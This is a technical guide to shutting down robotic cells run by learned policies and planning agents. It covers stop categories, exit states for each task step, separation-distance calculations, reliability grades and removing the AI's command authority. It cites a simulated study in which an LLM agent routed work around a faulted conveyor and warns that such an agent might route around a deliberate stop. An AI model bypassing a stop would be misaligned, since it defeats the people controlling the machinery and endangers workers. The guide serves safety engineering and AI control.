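# Shutdown Requirements for AI-Controlled Robotic Cells: Stop, Separate, Contain, Recover and Record

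## What a robotic cell is and what its shutdown must achieve

A robotic cell is a bounded work area that contains one or more robots, their tools, the machines they serve and the safeguards that protect people. Factories use cells for welding, painting, packaging and loading machine tools. In a conventional cell, a fixed program directs the robot, and shutting the cell down means safely stopping a known sequence of movements. In some recent trials, a learned model or an AI agent issues the commands instead. The shutdown then has to deal with both the moving machinery and a computer, perhaps in another building, that may keep sending instructions after the machinery has stopped.

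### The parts of a cell

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, lists four main parts of a robot system: the arm, the control system, the end-effector (the gripper or other tool at the wrist) and the teach pendant (a hand-held unit a technician uses to program the robot). The system together with conveyors, worktables and machine tools is called a robot "application". Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* describes a cell as an application with safeguards that protect people.

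These distinctions mean that the integrator, the company that assembles the cell, has to design the shutdown. The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) treats the robot alone as partly completed machinery. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished application, including the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machines. The manufacturer builds stop functions into the arm but cannot know whether it will carry a hot metal bolt or a box of paper tissues, to use the standard's examples. Only the integrator knows what a stopped arm will be holding and what will be underneath it.

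### From the AI controller to the motors

The AI controller, which may be a learned policy, a planning agent or both, sends motion targets to the robot controller. The robot controller is a conventional real-time computer that turns these targets into motor commands, and the motor drives regulate the current. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, describes a typical arrangement in which planning and policy run on graphics processors or similar chips, a microcontroller checks the robot's state and the requested targets, and the drives handle current.

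Software usually has a second route to the machinery, through *programmable logic controllers*, the computers that sequence factory equipment. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment, connects these controllers to higher-level systems, including AI agents. An agent with that access can start a conveyor or a clamp without sending anything to the robot controller.

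The safety controller is separate from this chain. It reads gate switches, scanners and emergency-stop buttons, and it can stop the machinery whatever the other computers command. Jenny Shern, general manager of the robotics company NexCOBOT, says in Automation World's *More Skilled, More Ubiquitous & More Safe* that AI handles perception and planning, real-time control produces smooth motion, and functional safety monitors independently and intervenes. This is a vendor's account of how a robot ought to be built, so an inspector would still have to check that a given cell has the independence she describes.

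Gao and colleagues point out that running control layers at different rates does not itself reject an expired or inadmissible command, so a layer that runs faster than the AI still needs a separate check to do that. Good obstacle avoidance does not make an AI controller a safety controller either. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot with a laser-based obstacle stop, but leaves that stop out of the safety case because nobody had established its reliability or independence. The safety case relies on an external light curtain instead.

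### What learned policies and planning agents change

To program a conventional robot, a technician moves the arm through a path while the controller stores a series of positions, which the robot then follows in automatic mode. OSHA notes that the movement is predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, although a complex program can contain rare movements that surprise people. An engineer can still read the program and work out where the arm might be when a stop is triggered.

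A learned policy is a neural network that computes the next movements from camera images, joint readings and often a written instruction, instead of following such a list of positions. Researchers call the versions that accept instructions *vision-language-action models*. Many of them issue an action chunk, a short series of future movements that the robot carries out before the next one arrives. Gao and colleagues report that one such policy, π0, predicts 50 movements at a time and executes either 16 of them at 20 per second or 25 at 50 per second before it plans again. The executed movements therefore last 0.8 or 0.5 seconds. Safety monitoring can continue during that interval, but new camera images do not change the planned series unless something interrupts it. An arm moving at 1 m/s could travel 80 or 50 cm in that time, guided by an old image.

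It is easy to overstate how far such policies have reached real factories. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study on a collaborative industrial arm, reports that most existing work is validated in simulation or on particular academic platforms. One of the better-documented exceptions is *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), in which a Siemens team deployed a learned policy at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two arms had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and put it in a cardboard package. The policy ran on an industrial computer with its own graphics processor. The team collected 2,535 demonstrations, or about ten hours, but the final success rates still fell short of its expectations. In 65% of the failed attempts in the unconstrained trials, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product, and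 in 23% the robot picked up several bags at once. The team also gave up on having the robot shake the bag to settle its contents, partly because these models have no memory by design and struggle with repetitive motion.

After a shutdown, a fixed program can resume at the step where it stopped, but a policy without memory computes its next movement from whatever the cameras show when someone switches it back on.

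Planning agents work at a higher level. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) used agents built on a large language model to run a simulated factory with six modules around a hexagonal conveyor. The agents called machine functions over OPC UA to move a plate, load it, insert a block and inspect the result. Software removed physically impossible calls from each agent's options but did not check for danger to people. The researchers set nine production challenges and ran each ten times. Two of their three arrangements of agents solved 93% of runs on average. The third, in which one agent coordinated the others and controlled the conveyor, was the only one to overcome a silent conveyor fault in all ten runs. In that fault, the belt reported success without moving. The coordinating agent sent the plates round the blocked segment,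 although nobody had programmed a response to the fault.

A production manager would welcome this behaviour, but it should worry the designer of a shutdown, because an agent that treats a motionless conveyor as an obstacle might treat a deliberately stopped one the same way. Köhle and colleagues did not test that case, and their factory was a simulation. Still, a cell that relies on the agent to recognise and respect a stop depends on behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

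### The example cell

In a hypothetical cell, an arm with a vacuum gripper loads 20 kg steel plates into a machining centre, a computer-controlled machine tool. The arm lifts the plates to 1.5 m and moves at up to 1 m/s. A learned policy on a local computer directs the arm. A planning agent on a remote server schedules the work. It can write to the cell controller, which sequences the machines, and to a conveyor shared with neighbouring cells.

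The plate has far more energy from its height than from its motion. At full speed its kinetic energy is 10 joules, while at a height of 1.5 m its potential energy is about 294 joules. Stopping the arm removes only the 10 joules. If the gripper then loses vacuum, the plate hits the floor at roughly 5.4 m/s, more than five times the speed at which the arm was moving it.

### Normal stop, protective stop, emergency stop, "kill switch"

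ISO 10218-1 lists three stopping functions under separate headings, and they differ in what starts them and why. (How and when the motors lose power is another matter, which engineers sort into stop categories.)

A normal stop is the routine way to end work, for example at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the standards committee, explains that the robot must stop safely, without dropping its load. It adds that the 2025 edition calls for a normal stop partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. In the example cell, the arm would set down its plate before stopping.

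A safeguard triggers a protective stop. When someone opens the gate or crosses a light curtain, the safety controller halts the hazardous movement without anyone pressing a button. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the OPC UA standard, uses a definition from ISO 10218 that adds that a protective stop retains the program logic to make restarting easier. This is convenient with a fixed program, but with a learned policy it may preserve outdated actions, such as the rest of an action chunk computed before a person walked in.

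An emergency stop begins with one deliberate human action, usually pressing a red button, and it must end all hazardous machine functions. The humanoid-robot team classes it as supplementary, although newcomers often take it for the main protection. The team relies first on the light curtain and the layout of the workspace. The default requirements in ISO 10218-2 are consistent with this approach. According to IBF Solutions, they set a higher grade of reliability for the protective stop (performance level d) than for the emergency stop (level c). A good design does not depend on a person noticing the danger or reaching the button.

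"Kill switch" is a looser phrase. On a factory floor it usually means the red button. In politics it means a way of halting an advanced AI system, as in the California order and the stalled federal bill that The Indian Express (2026) describes. The same article explains that an AI service can run across many data centres, so unlike a factory machine, it has no single plug to pull. *The Law of Stop* (2026) tabulates halting provisions from laws and voluntary frameworks, and repeatedly lists the target of the stop as "the AI system". A provision of that type could shut down the remote planning agent in the example cell and leave a plate hanging over the floor. The red button would halt the arm but leave the agent connected, unless somebody had designed it to do more. Neither is a complete shutdown, so "kill switch" is more useful as a name for the whole shutdown design.

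### Five requirements

A complete shutdown has to answer five questions.

| Requirement | Question | How the example cell could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Has dangerous motion ended? | The arm is still moving when a worker comes within reach. |
| Separate | Can the AI still command anything? | The arm is still, but the planning agent starts the conveyor. |
| Contain | Can what remains do harm or spread? | The plate hangs from a gripper that is losing vacuum. |
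| Recover | Can people enter and restart safely? | A technician moves the plate, and the arm resumes a movement computed for its old position. |
| Record | Can the event be reconstructed? | Nobody can establish which computer sent the last command. |

This list is an analytical breakdown and does not come from a standard. ISO 10218-1 covers much of the same material under separate headings for stopping functions, position holding, hazardous energy, restart interlocks and cybersecurity. None of its clause headings mentions recording events.

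Here, "separate" means removing the AI's command authority (its technical ability and its permission to make the machinery act). In machine safety, the word often refers to people. *Speed and separation monitoring*, one of the techniques in ISO 10218-2, keeps a protective distance between a person and a moving robot. That distance depends on how long the robot takes to react and come to rest, so it belongs under "stop". *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) also distinguishes withdrawing authority from physically stopping. It is a draft proposal from a small company, without an experiment behind it, but the distinction applies in the example cell, where the agent can lose its permissions while the arm is still finishing a chunk. Conventional robotics has a related idea, the *single point of control*. OSHA defines it as the ability to operate a robot so that, when one source has control, only that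 source can start motion and no other can override it. The rule protects a technician holding a teach pendant from somebody else's start command, and a planning agent on a remote server is another possible source of such commands.

Containment covers energy as well as objects. OSHA lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders among the places where a robot system can hold hazardous energy. "Spread" refers to effects beyond the cell's boundary, which in the example would most obviously travel through the shared conveyor. Plates may pile up at a neighbouring cell, or the agent's earlier instructions may still be pending there.

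Recovery involves two easily confused permissions, one for the machinery to move again and one for the AI to control it. In the humanoid-robot design, the safety logic stays latched after any stop until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged it at a panel. That reset gives only the first permission. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that the robot should resume only after someone or something has resolved the original condition and renewed the authority to act. In the example cell, a technician's pressing reset after freeing a jammed plate should not by itself return control of the arm to the policy.

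When a cell running a fixed program stops, an investigator can learn much of the reason from the step it had reached. A learned policy leaves no comparable record unless the cell has saved the camera images, the action chunk and the model version in use. Eide and Holt propose keeping raw logs that operators can add to but not alter, separate from the working data the system uses to determine its current permissions, because a restart could otherwise overwrite the evidence of why the cell stopped.

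## Deciding what state the cell must end in

Designing a stop starts with deciding what state it should leave the machinery in. The safe state changes from one step of the task to the next. Switching off is right for a parked arm with an empty gripper, but it is a poor choice during most of the example cell's work, because a physical action takes time and can be more dangerous halfway through than before it starts or after it finishes.

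### Why "off" is not always safe

If the shutdown cuts all power while the arm is carrying a plate, the vacuum pump also stops. The brakes may then hold the arm still while the plate falls.

If the power fails when a clamp in the machining centre is half closed on the plate, the gripper may already have let go, and the clamp does not yet have a firm hold. What happens next depends on the clamp's *fail position*, the position an actuator takes when it loses power or air pressure. The designer must choose in advance between a clamp that springs open, which frees a trapped hand but also releases the plate, and one that springs shut, which secures the plate but also grips anything else in the way.

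When a cutter is engaged in a metal plate, it is usually better to back it out before stopping the spindle, although this takes another moment of powered movement. If the spindle stops while the machine is still feeding the plate into the cutter, the cutter can break. If everything stops at once, the cutter may jam in the plate and somebody has to free it by hand.

In each of these cases, some of the machinery needs power after the decision to stop. Robot makers already allow for this to a limited extent. Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* describes a "soft" emergency stop, which brakes every moving robot quickly but leaves the motors powered so that the axes do not sag. Brooks reserves it for less severe errors, which is sensible because a powered motor can still move.

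### Robots that fall when the power goes

The case against cutting power is clearest for a robot that needs power to stay standing. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety vendor FORT Robotics, writes that cutting power will typically make a stationary arm safe. A walking humanoid would fall, and he argues that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Bivans has a commercial interest in more elaborate safety systems, and his remark about stationary arms overlooks what the arm may be holding, but the manufacturers' instructions support his point about falling.

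Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, part of the documentation for its four-legged robot Spot, describes two levels of stop. One cuts power to the actuators immediately. The other has the robot try to stop and sit down before the power is cut. The company's *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt cut makes the robot drop, and encourages developers to use the gentler option where possible. UBTECH's *Shutdown Procedure*, for a humanoid, tells the operator to fix the robot to a protective stand and lift it before pressing the emergency stop. AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* tells the operator to seat the robot on a platform 35–40 cm high, switch to a damping mode in which the joints resist movement, and then remove all torque. If the robot must stop immediately, AgiBot tells the operator to go straight to zero torque, presumably accepting a fall as the lesser harm.

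These procedures work when the operator has time to prepare. An emergency stop can come at any moment, and two research groups have studied what happens then. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a "safe-stoppable envelope" as the set of states from which a fixed fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable standing pose without a fall or collision. The team's humanoid, a Unitree G1, took an object from a conveyor cart, walked to another area and put it down. The team replayed moments from this task in simulation and triggered the fallback at each one. In one evenly spaced sample of 12,564 moments, the stop failed in 28.7% of cases.

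The risk peaked while the robot was picking up and placing the object, not while it was walking. In a typical failure, the legs stood still while the upper body hit something. The fallback controller moved the arms to a default posture without any information about the surroundings. An arm bolted to the floor could fail in the same way, for example by swinging back to its home position with a plate half inside a machine.

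Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping policy for the same model of robot, together with two estimators of whether an upright stop is still possible. Unless both estimates are favourable for five consecutive readings, the robot abandons the attempt and switches to damping, because forcing an upright stop can be worse than a controlled fall. In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 episodes that began from unfamiliar human movements. It had difficulty at speeds of around 2–3 m/s. In a separate simulated test, the strictest version of the decision rule approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed and rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 that would have succeeded. Each of those rejections would have switched a recoverable robot to damping.

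The hardware evidence is more limited. The researchers attempted 30 stops in each of five movement sequences. The robot failed one to three times in each of the three easiest sequences and 28 times in the hardest. Nobody had logged the robot's pose, so the researchers inferred the falls from the estimators' own readings.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that an immediate stop may sometimes fail when briefly continuing the task would return the robot to a state from which it could stop. Their system cannot account for such cases. Sun and colleagues, who faced the same difficulty, suggest a recovery controller that would first steer the robot back into the envelope, but they have not built one. The safest response to a stop request will therefore sometimes include a little more movement.

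### Choosing an exit for each step

The example cell is easier to plan for than a walking robot. Its arm cannot fall over and its task has only a few steps, so an engineer can work out the end states on paper.

The integrator lists the steps and the hazards that a halt would leave at each one, then chooses an end state for every step. The exit plan records each end state, who approved it, and the maximum time the cell may take to reach it.

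Four kinds of exit are enough for this cell:

- **Immediate halt:** the motors lose power at once.
- **Controlled halt and hold:** the arm brakes under power, then keeps its position and its load.
- **Set down then halt:** the arm puts its load on a prepared surface before stopping.
- **Finish then halt:** the machinery completes the current movement as far as the next stable point and starts nothing new.

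The table applies these exits to a case where the AI controller has lost its permission to act, nobody is inside the cell and all the equipment works. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | What a badly timed halt could leave | Exit | End state | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No additional hazard | Immediate halt | Arm parked, motors off | 0.5 s |
| Approach with empty gripper | A sagging arm, if the motors lose power before the brakes hold | Controlled halt and hold | Arm still, gripper empty | 1 s |
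| Plate in the air | 20 kg hanging from the gripper | Set down then halt | Plate on an empty stand, arm clear of it | 10 s |
| Plate half inserted | Plate balanced on an edge, machine door blocked | Finish then halt | Plate flat in the fixture and clamped, arm outside the machine | 6 s |
| Clamp closing | Plate secure in neither clamp nor gripper | Finish then halt | Clamp shut at full pressure, gripper still attached | 2 s |
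| Machining | Cutter jammed in the metal | Finish then halt | Current cut complete, cutter withdrawn, spindle stopped | 60 s |
| Conveyor transfer | Plate lying across two belts | Finish then halt | Plate wholly on one belt, no new transfers | 5 s |

The ten-second limit for the plate in the air allows six seconds to lower it 1.5 m at a cautious 0.25 m/s and four seconds to reach the stand. The plan works only if the stand is empty, so it must be kept empty during normal operation.

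The half-inserted plate is harder to decide. Holding it there would rely on the vacuum for the whole shutdown, and backing it out would leave the arm carrying its full weight again. Finishing the insertion requires the least further movement if the plate is straight. If the plate has caught on the fixture, the arm should stop and hold, because pushing harder would make things worse.

For the machining centre, "finish" means one cut, not the whole batch. The machine runs its own fixed program, so the cut is no more dangerous when the AI controller loses permission. The conveyor can finish a transfer only if the neighbouring belt has free space; otherwise, the plate should stay on its own side. The integrator can propose the conveyor's row of the table, but whoever is responsible for the neighbouring cell also has to approve it.

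Some factories will have done part of this work already. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article published by Automation World in November, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) proposes approved exit states for autonomous robots and notes that existing control schemes may already define some of them. The article's examples include fail positions, safety functions, the batch-control standard ISA-88 and PackML, a standard set of machine states that distinguishes holding, stopping and aborting. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking what these cover. That check would be useful in the example cell, where a sequencing program could report "held" without anyone having specified whether the vacuum pump stays on.

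Gill-Lakhowal also calls for a record of who approved each exit, what authority existed throughout the action and how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the actuator. This delay is easy to miss when setting time limits. If withdrawing permission only blocks new action chunks, the arm will still finish the current one. The robot controller should instead discard the remaining movements and begin the exit at once, and the time limit should run from the moment of withdrawal.

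### Hazard, fault or withdrawn permission

The table covers only one reason for leaving a step. Gill-Lakhowal separates withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard, and points out that a safe action can still be unauthorised. For example, a supervisor might revoke the planning agent's permission because it has scheduled the wrong job, even though the arm is moving correctly. Nothing dangerous is happening, so there is time to put the plate down.

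If a person walks into the cell, the arm should stop and hold the plate, because setting it down would mean moving 20 kg of steel near somebody whose next step is unpredictable. The arm can set the plate down after the person has left. A closing clamp with a hand in it should reverse or stop, even if its exit in the table is to finish closing. A hazard therefore has to override any exit that involves further movement near the person.

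A fault matters mainly because it can disable equipment the exit depends on. If a camera fails, the arm may still be able to set the plate down, provided the stand is always in the same place. If the vacuum leaks, the arm can still move, but the suction may not hold the plate for ten seconds, so it could be better to lower the plate straight down onto clear floor. If a motor drive fails, the arm cannot lower anything in a controlled way and has to hold its position on the brakes. Each row of a real exit plan would need a fallback for such faults.

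Spot uses a simpler scheme, with the same response to a communication fault and a withdrawn permission. According to Boston Dynamics, the robot turns off motor power if a computer registered with its software stop fails to check in, or checks in but denies permission to operate. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide R2.0 VA*, an older manual, describes a timed exit for a lost wireless link, in which the robot sits after three seconds and the motors shut off after eight. This exit needs no outside message, so it can work when the network has failed. But it suits a robot that can sit down almost anywhere and usually carries nothing dangerous. In the example cell, the same response to every reason for stopping would either drop plates or move them around people.

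In ARC-2, Eide and Holt build on their distinction between withdrawing authority and physically stopping, and argue that deciding to stop carries its own risks. In their example, revoking a robot's authorisation while it is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair could cause the harm that revocation is supposed to prevent. They also cite the EU AI Act, which calls for a stop procedure that halts a system "in a safe state".

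The proposed shutdown sequence is graduated. The robot first enters a restricted fallback mode, then reduces its speed and autonomy and continues the current action to a safe intermediate point. It then asks a qualified human to take over. If nobody does within a set time, it makes a controlled stop. A collision or a breach of a force limit may justify an immediate emergency stop, whatever the task.

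This sequence would need adapting for the example cell. An operator could hardly walk to a panel, understand the situation and take control of a hanging plate within ten seconds, so the handover should come after the plate is set down. Eide and Holt give no time budgets for their steps. ARC-2 and the Automation World article are both untested proposals. The distinction they both draw is persuasive because the physical examples support it, but nobody has yet shown that either scheme reduces accidents.

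### Who should carry out the exit

A serious objection to letting the cell finish its current action is that somebody may have withdrawn the AI's permission because it was behaving badly. Finishing first would then leave a misbehaving controller in charge of a heavy plate for several more seconds. ARC-2 is open to this objection because it has "the system" complete its current action without specifying which computer controls that action.

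The AI should have no part in the exit. When the AI loses permission, the robot controller stops accepting its commands and runs a stored routine that engineers wrote and tested in advance. The cell controller does the same for the clamp and the conveyor. The task may continue for a few seconds under these routines, but the AI's control of it ends immediately. The *Simplex architecture* is a well-established precedent for this arrangement. Eide and Holt describe it as switching from a high-performance controller to a provably safe backup when the first leaves its verified limits, and they regard it as complementary to their own scheme.

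This works only if the stored routine can succeed from wherever the AI has left the arm. The humanoid that hit its surroundings during a stop shows how a conventional-looking fallback can fail in this way. In the example cell, the integrator would have to restrict the learned policy, during normal work, to positions from which the routine has a clear path to the stand. The robot controller would reject any target outside that region. Engineers can check this region with ordinary geometry because the arm's base, the machine and the stand do not move. If the arm still ends up outside the region, or the exit exceeds its time limit, the fallback is a controlled halt and hold.

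A learned monitor could give useful early warning that the AI is approaching a state from which a stop would fail, but it is not a substitute for this planning. Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety grade, because it can identify more than 99% of such states. That claim goes too far. The 99% figure came from simulation, at a setting where the monitor correctly recognised only 62% of the safe states. On five new runs with the real robot, at a different setting, it caught 94.1% of the unsafe states. A safety grade for equipment in continuous use also depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which a score on a sample of states does not measure.

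The stored routine can fail too, and a plain power cut is much easier to verify, which is a good reason to use an immediate halt wherever it is safe and to keep the other routines few and short. Eide and Holt leave open whether withdrawing authority counts as a safety function that needs a formal reliability grade. In the example cell, the answer depends largely on the layout. If the fence and light curtain reliably keep people out from under the plate, a failed set-down damages only equipment. If somebody could be standing there, the set-down routine protects a person and needs a grade to match. Moving the plate's path away from people will often be cheaper than certifying the routine.

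## Stopping dangerous motion in time

If a person walks into the example cell while the arm is carrying a plate, the arm has to stop before the person can touch it. A scanner near the floor detects the person's legs within a fraction of a second, but the arm keeps moving while the signal passes through the safety controller and the motors slow down. The integrator has to place the scanner far enough out to allow for that delay. The equipment that responds to the scanner also has to work when needed, even if nobody has walked into the cell for years.

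### Stop categories and drive functions

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to whether and when the motors lose power. Many modern motor drives have a built-in function for each category.

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function | Allowed as an emergency stop under ISO 13850? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once and mechanical brakes stop the arm | Safe torque off (STO) | Yes |
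| 1 | The motors slow the arm to rest, then lose power | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Yes |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm to rest and stay powered | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | No |

Safe torque off prevents the drive from producing torque but does not disconnect it from the mains, so parts of the drive can remain live. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches two versions of safe stop 1 to category 1. SS1-r monitors the deceleration, while SS1-t simply removes the torque after a set time. Safe stop 2 uses the motors to hold the arm in position and monitors it for movement.

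*Stop Categories*, a reposted engineering guide, states the limit on emergency stops but adds that a Canadian standard permits category 2. The US electrical standard NFPA 79 restricted emergency stops to category 0 until a 2002 revision also allowed category 1, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*. Brooks Automation's "soft" emergency stop leaves the motors powered, so it looks like a category 2 stop and would not qualify as an emergency stop under ISO 13850.

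The rules for a protective stop are looser. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German accident insurers, allows a category 2 stop if a safety function monitors the standstill. This stop could suit the example cell when somebody steps in while the arm is carrying a plate, because the arm could hold still and later continue without releasing its brakes. However, the stop category covers only the motors, not the gripper.

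A category 0 stop needs the fewest working parts, but repeated hard stops wear out the brakes, which DGUV warns makes the system less safe. A category 1 stop reduces brake wear but relies on drive electronics that are not normally suitable for safety functions. If they fail during the stop, the arm may coast or even accelerate. DGUV considers this unlikely, since a defective drive would usually cause trouble during production first, but it still calls for a safe timer that cuts the power regardless. *Safe collaboration with ABB robots* (Behnisch, 2008) describes the same fallback, in which the controller makes a category 0 stop if the arm has not stopped within the allotted time.

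Suppose the timer allows 0.5 s and the mechanical brakes then need another 0.3 s. An arm with a failed drive would take at least 0.8 s to stop, twice as long as the example arm normally needs. A monitor that checks the deceleration could cut the power much sooner, which is a good reason to prefer SS1-r where people may be close.

### From the scanner to a stationary arm

The example cell's scanner sweeps a laser beam through a horizontal plane 200 mm above the floor. When it has detected a leg for long enough to rule out a speck of dust, it switches off two output signals. This takes 0.08 s. Each signal has its own wire to the safety controller and normally sits at 24 volts, so a broken wire has the same effect as a detected person.

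A short circuit between the wires is more dangerous, because it could keep a signal on after the scanner has switched it off. According to Behnisch, the sensor briefly interrupts its outputs, typically for less than 10 milliseconds, and the receiver checks for these interruptions to detect whether the two wires have become connected. The interruptions are too short to cause a stop.

Two processors in the safety controller read the signals separately and compare their results. If either processor detects that a stop is required, or if their results differ, the controller signals the drives to stop. This step takes 0.05 s. The drives then carry out a safe stop 1, in which the motors slow the arm, the brakes close to hold it, and the drives remove the torque. The arm is at rest 0.40 s after the drives receive the stop signal and 0.53 s after the person's leg entered the scan plane.

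The stop does not wait for the robot controller to discard the rest of the action chunk.

An emergency-stop button feeds the same safety controller through two contacts. It avoids the scanner's 0.08 s delay, but if somebody takes 2 s to press it, the arm can travel 2 m first. DGUV advises that an emergency stop should also act on adjoining equipment, such as material handling, that would be hazardous if it kept running. In the example cell, that could include the shared conveyor.

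### How load and speed change the stopping time

DGUV divides a robot's stopping time, here 0.40 s for the arm, into a nearly constant reaction time and a braking time that depends on the load, the speed and how far the arm is extended. In a category 0 stop, the braking time also depends on the temperature, wear and dirtiness of the brakes.

DGUV illustrates this with an articulated robot at maximum load and speed. Its main joints turn a further 17 to 63 degrees before stopping, depending on the joint, the extension of the arm and the stop category. A point 1 m from the joint therefore travels between 30 cm and 1.1 m.

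The example arm is easier to stop because it moves at no more than 1 m/s. If 0.10 s of its stopping time is reaction and 0.30 s is steady braking, it travels 250 mm after receiving the signal. At half the speed and with the same deceleration, it would stop in 0.25 s and travel about 90 mm. A heavier load that lengthened the braking time by a fifth would add 0.06 s, in which a walking person covers nearly 10 cm.

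According to DGUV, ISO 10218-1 requires robot makers to publish braking distances for category 1 stops at 33%, 66% and 100% of the arm's maximum load, speed and extension. Both DGUV and Behnisch tell integrators to measure on the finished installation as well, because the published figures cannot account for every gripper and workpiece.

With a fixed program, the integrator can find the worst point on a known path and measure there. A learned policy may reach for the same plate in a different posture each time. It may also pick up two plates that have stuck together, as the policy in the Siemens packaging trial sometimes did with bags. The integrator should therefore measure with the arm fully extended and carrying the heaviest load the gripper could plausibly lift. The safety controller must also enforce the 1 m/s limit by monitoring the arm's speed and stopping it if it goes faster. If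 the limit exists only in the policy's training or settings, the 0.40 s figure depends on the AI keeping to that limit.

### How reliable the stop has to be

A stop that works in every demonstration can still fail later, for example because a relay contact has welded shut. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. At PL d, the probability of a dangerous failure, meaning one that would prevent the stop from working when needed, is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

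At the weaker end of that band, a function in continuous use would fail dangerously about once in 114 years, so a company running 1,000 such functions around the clock could expect almost nine dangerous failures a year. Most would injure nobody, provided the equipment detected the fault before the next person entered the cell.

The required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. In the example cell, the arm and its plate could seriously injure somebody. People should rarely be near it, but they would have little chance of getting out of the way. On the risk graph that DGUV reproduces from ISO 13849-1, this combination gives PL d, which is also the ISO 10218 default for a protective stop.

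DGUV pairs PL d with a *category 3* structure, which is unrelated to the stop categories. No single fault may disable the safety function in this structure, and the system must detect at least some faults. It usually has two channels that can each stop the machine. The channels compare data, and feedback signals show whether the power contactors have opened. Without these checks, one channel could fail unnoticed and leave the cell relying on the other for months.

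Two channels give less protection against common-cause failures, because a single overheated cabinet or a shared software error can disable both.

The grade also applies to the complete chain, and the failure rates of its parts add up. If the scanner, the safety controller and the drives each had a rate of 0.4 dangerous failures per million hours, each would meet PL d alone, but their combined rate of 1.2 would be too high.

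### How far away the scanner has to be

ISO 13855 gives the method for positioning scanners, light curtains and other safeguards. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition, replaced the edition of 2010. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* sets out the current formula for a fixed safeguard:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance between the detection zone and the hazard zone. K is a person's approach speed, set at 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a moving hand or arm. T is the response time of the whole system, from detection until the machine is safe. DDS is how far a body part can reach past the safeguard before triggering it. Z is an allowance for other factors, such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

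| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.08 s × 1,600 mm/s | 128 mm |
| Safety controller | 0.05 s × 1,600 mm/s | 80 mm |
| Arm | 0.40 s × 1,600 mm/s | 640 mm |
| Walking distance | Sum of the above | 848 mm |
| Reach allowance (DDS) | Scan plane 200 mm above the floor | 1,120 mm |
| Separation distance before Z | | 1,968 mm |

The reach allowance is the largest item because a scanner at shin height detects the legs, while the person's hands may be well in front of them. The 1,120 mm figure comes from the 2010 edition, which subtracted 0.4 times the height of the scan plane from 1,200 mm. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, the current edition replaces this formula with fixed values for people walking parallel to the detection plane. An integrator designing a new cell has to take the value from the current edition. If that value were 1,200 mm, the most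 the old formula could give, the total would rise to 2,048 mm.

The calculation also sets Z to zero, which is too optimistic for a real scanner. DGUV's research institute describes laser scanners as very imprecise at the edges of their detection zones and says users must add the supplement the manufacturer specifies. The response time needs a margin too. Pilz explains that integrators should use the highest of ten measurements, or include a tolerance in the sum if they calculate the time instead. A 10% tolerance on the example cell's 0.53 s would add 85 mm.

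The distance runs from the scan field to the edge of the hazard zone, which for a moving arm is the whole space that the arm and its plate can sweep through. Speed and separation monitoring instead uses the arm's current position, and Pilz's formula for it adds a term for how far the hazard moves during the stop. For the example arm at full speed, this term is 380 mm, made up of 230 mm before braking begins and 150 mm during braking.

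The ISO standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. Somebody running at 3 m/s would cover 1,590 mm in 0.53 s, leaving 378 mm of the calculated 1,968 mm for their outstretched arms. The standard also excludes ejected materials and gravity falls, so the calculated distance may not protect people from a plate that slides off the gripper during a hard stop.

Now suppose the integrator adds an AI step that checks a camera image to confirm that the scanner has detected a person and not a passing trolley. If this takes 0.3 s and the stop has to wait for the result, the person walks another 480 mm, so the separation distance grows to 2,448 mm and the cell needs more floor space. The AI can also block a correct stop. If the AI instead runs alongside the scanner and can only trigger additional stops, the separation distance stays at 1,968 mm.

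### What may trigger a stop

A tall enough fence avoids the timing problem by keeping people out of reach. In the table that DGUV reproduces, a fence 2.2 m high needs no extra distance from a hazard 1.6 m above the floor, while a 1.4 m fence needs 1.1 m. People still have to get in to clear jams and maintain the machines, so the fence needs a gate with a switch connected to the safety controller. If the controller takes 0.05 s to respond and the arm takes 0.40 s to stop, a person can walk 720 mm after opening the gate before the arm stops. If the arm can reach within 720 mm of the gate, the gate needs a lock that keeps it shut until the arm has stopped.

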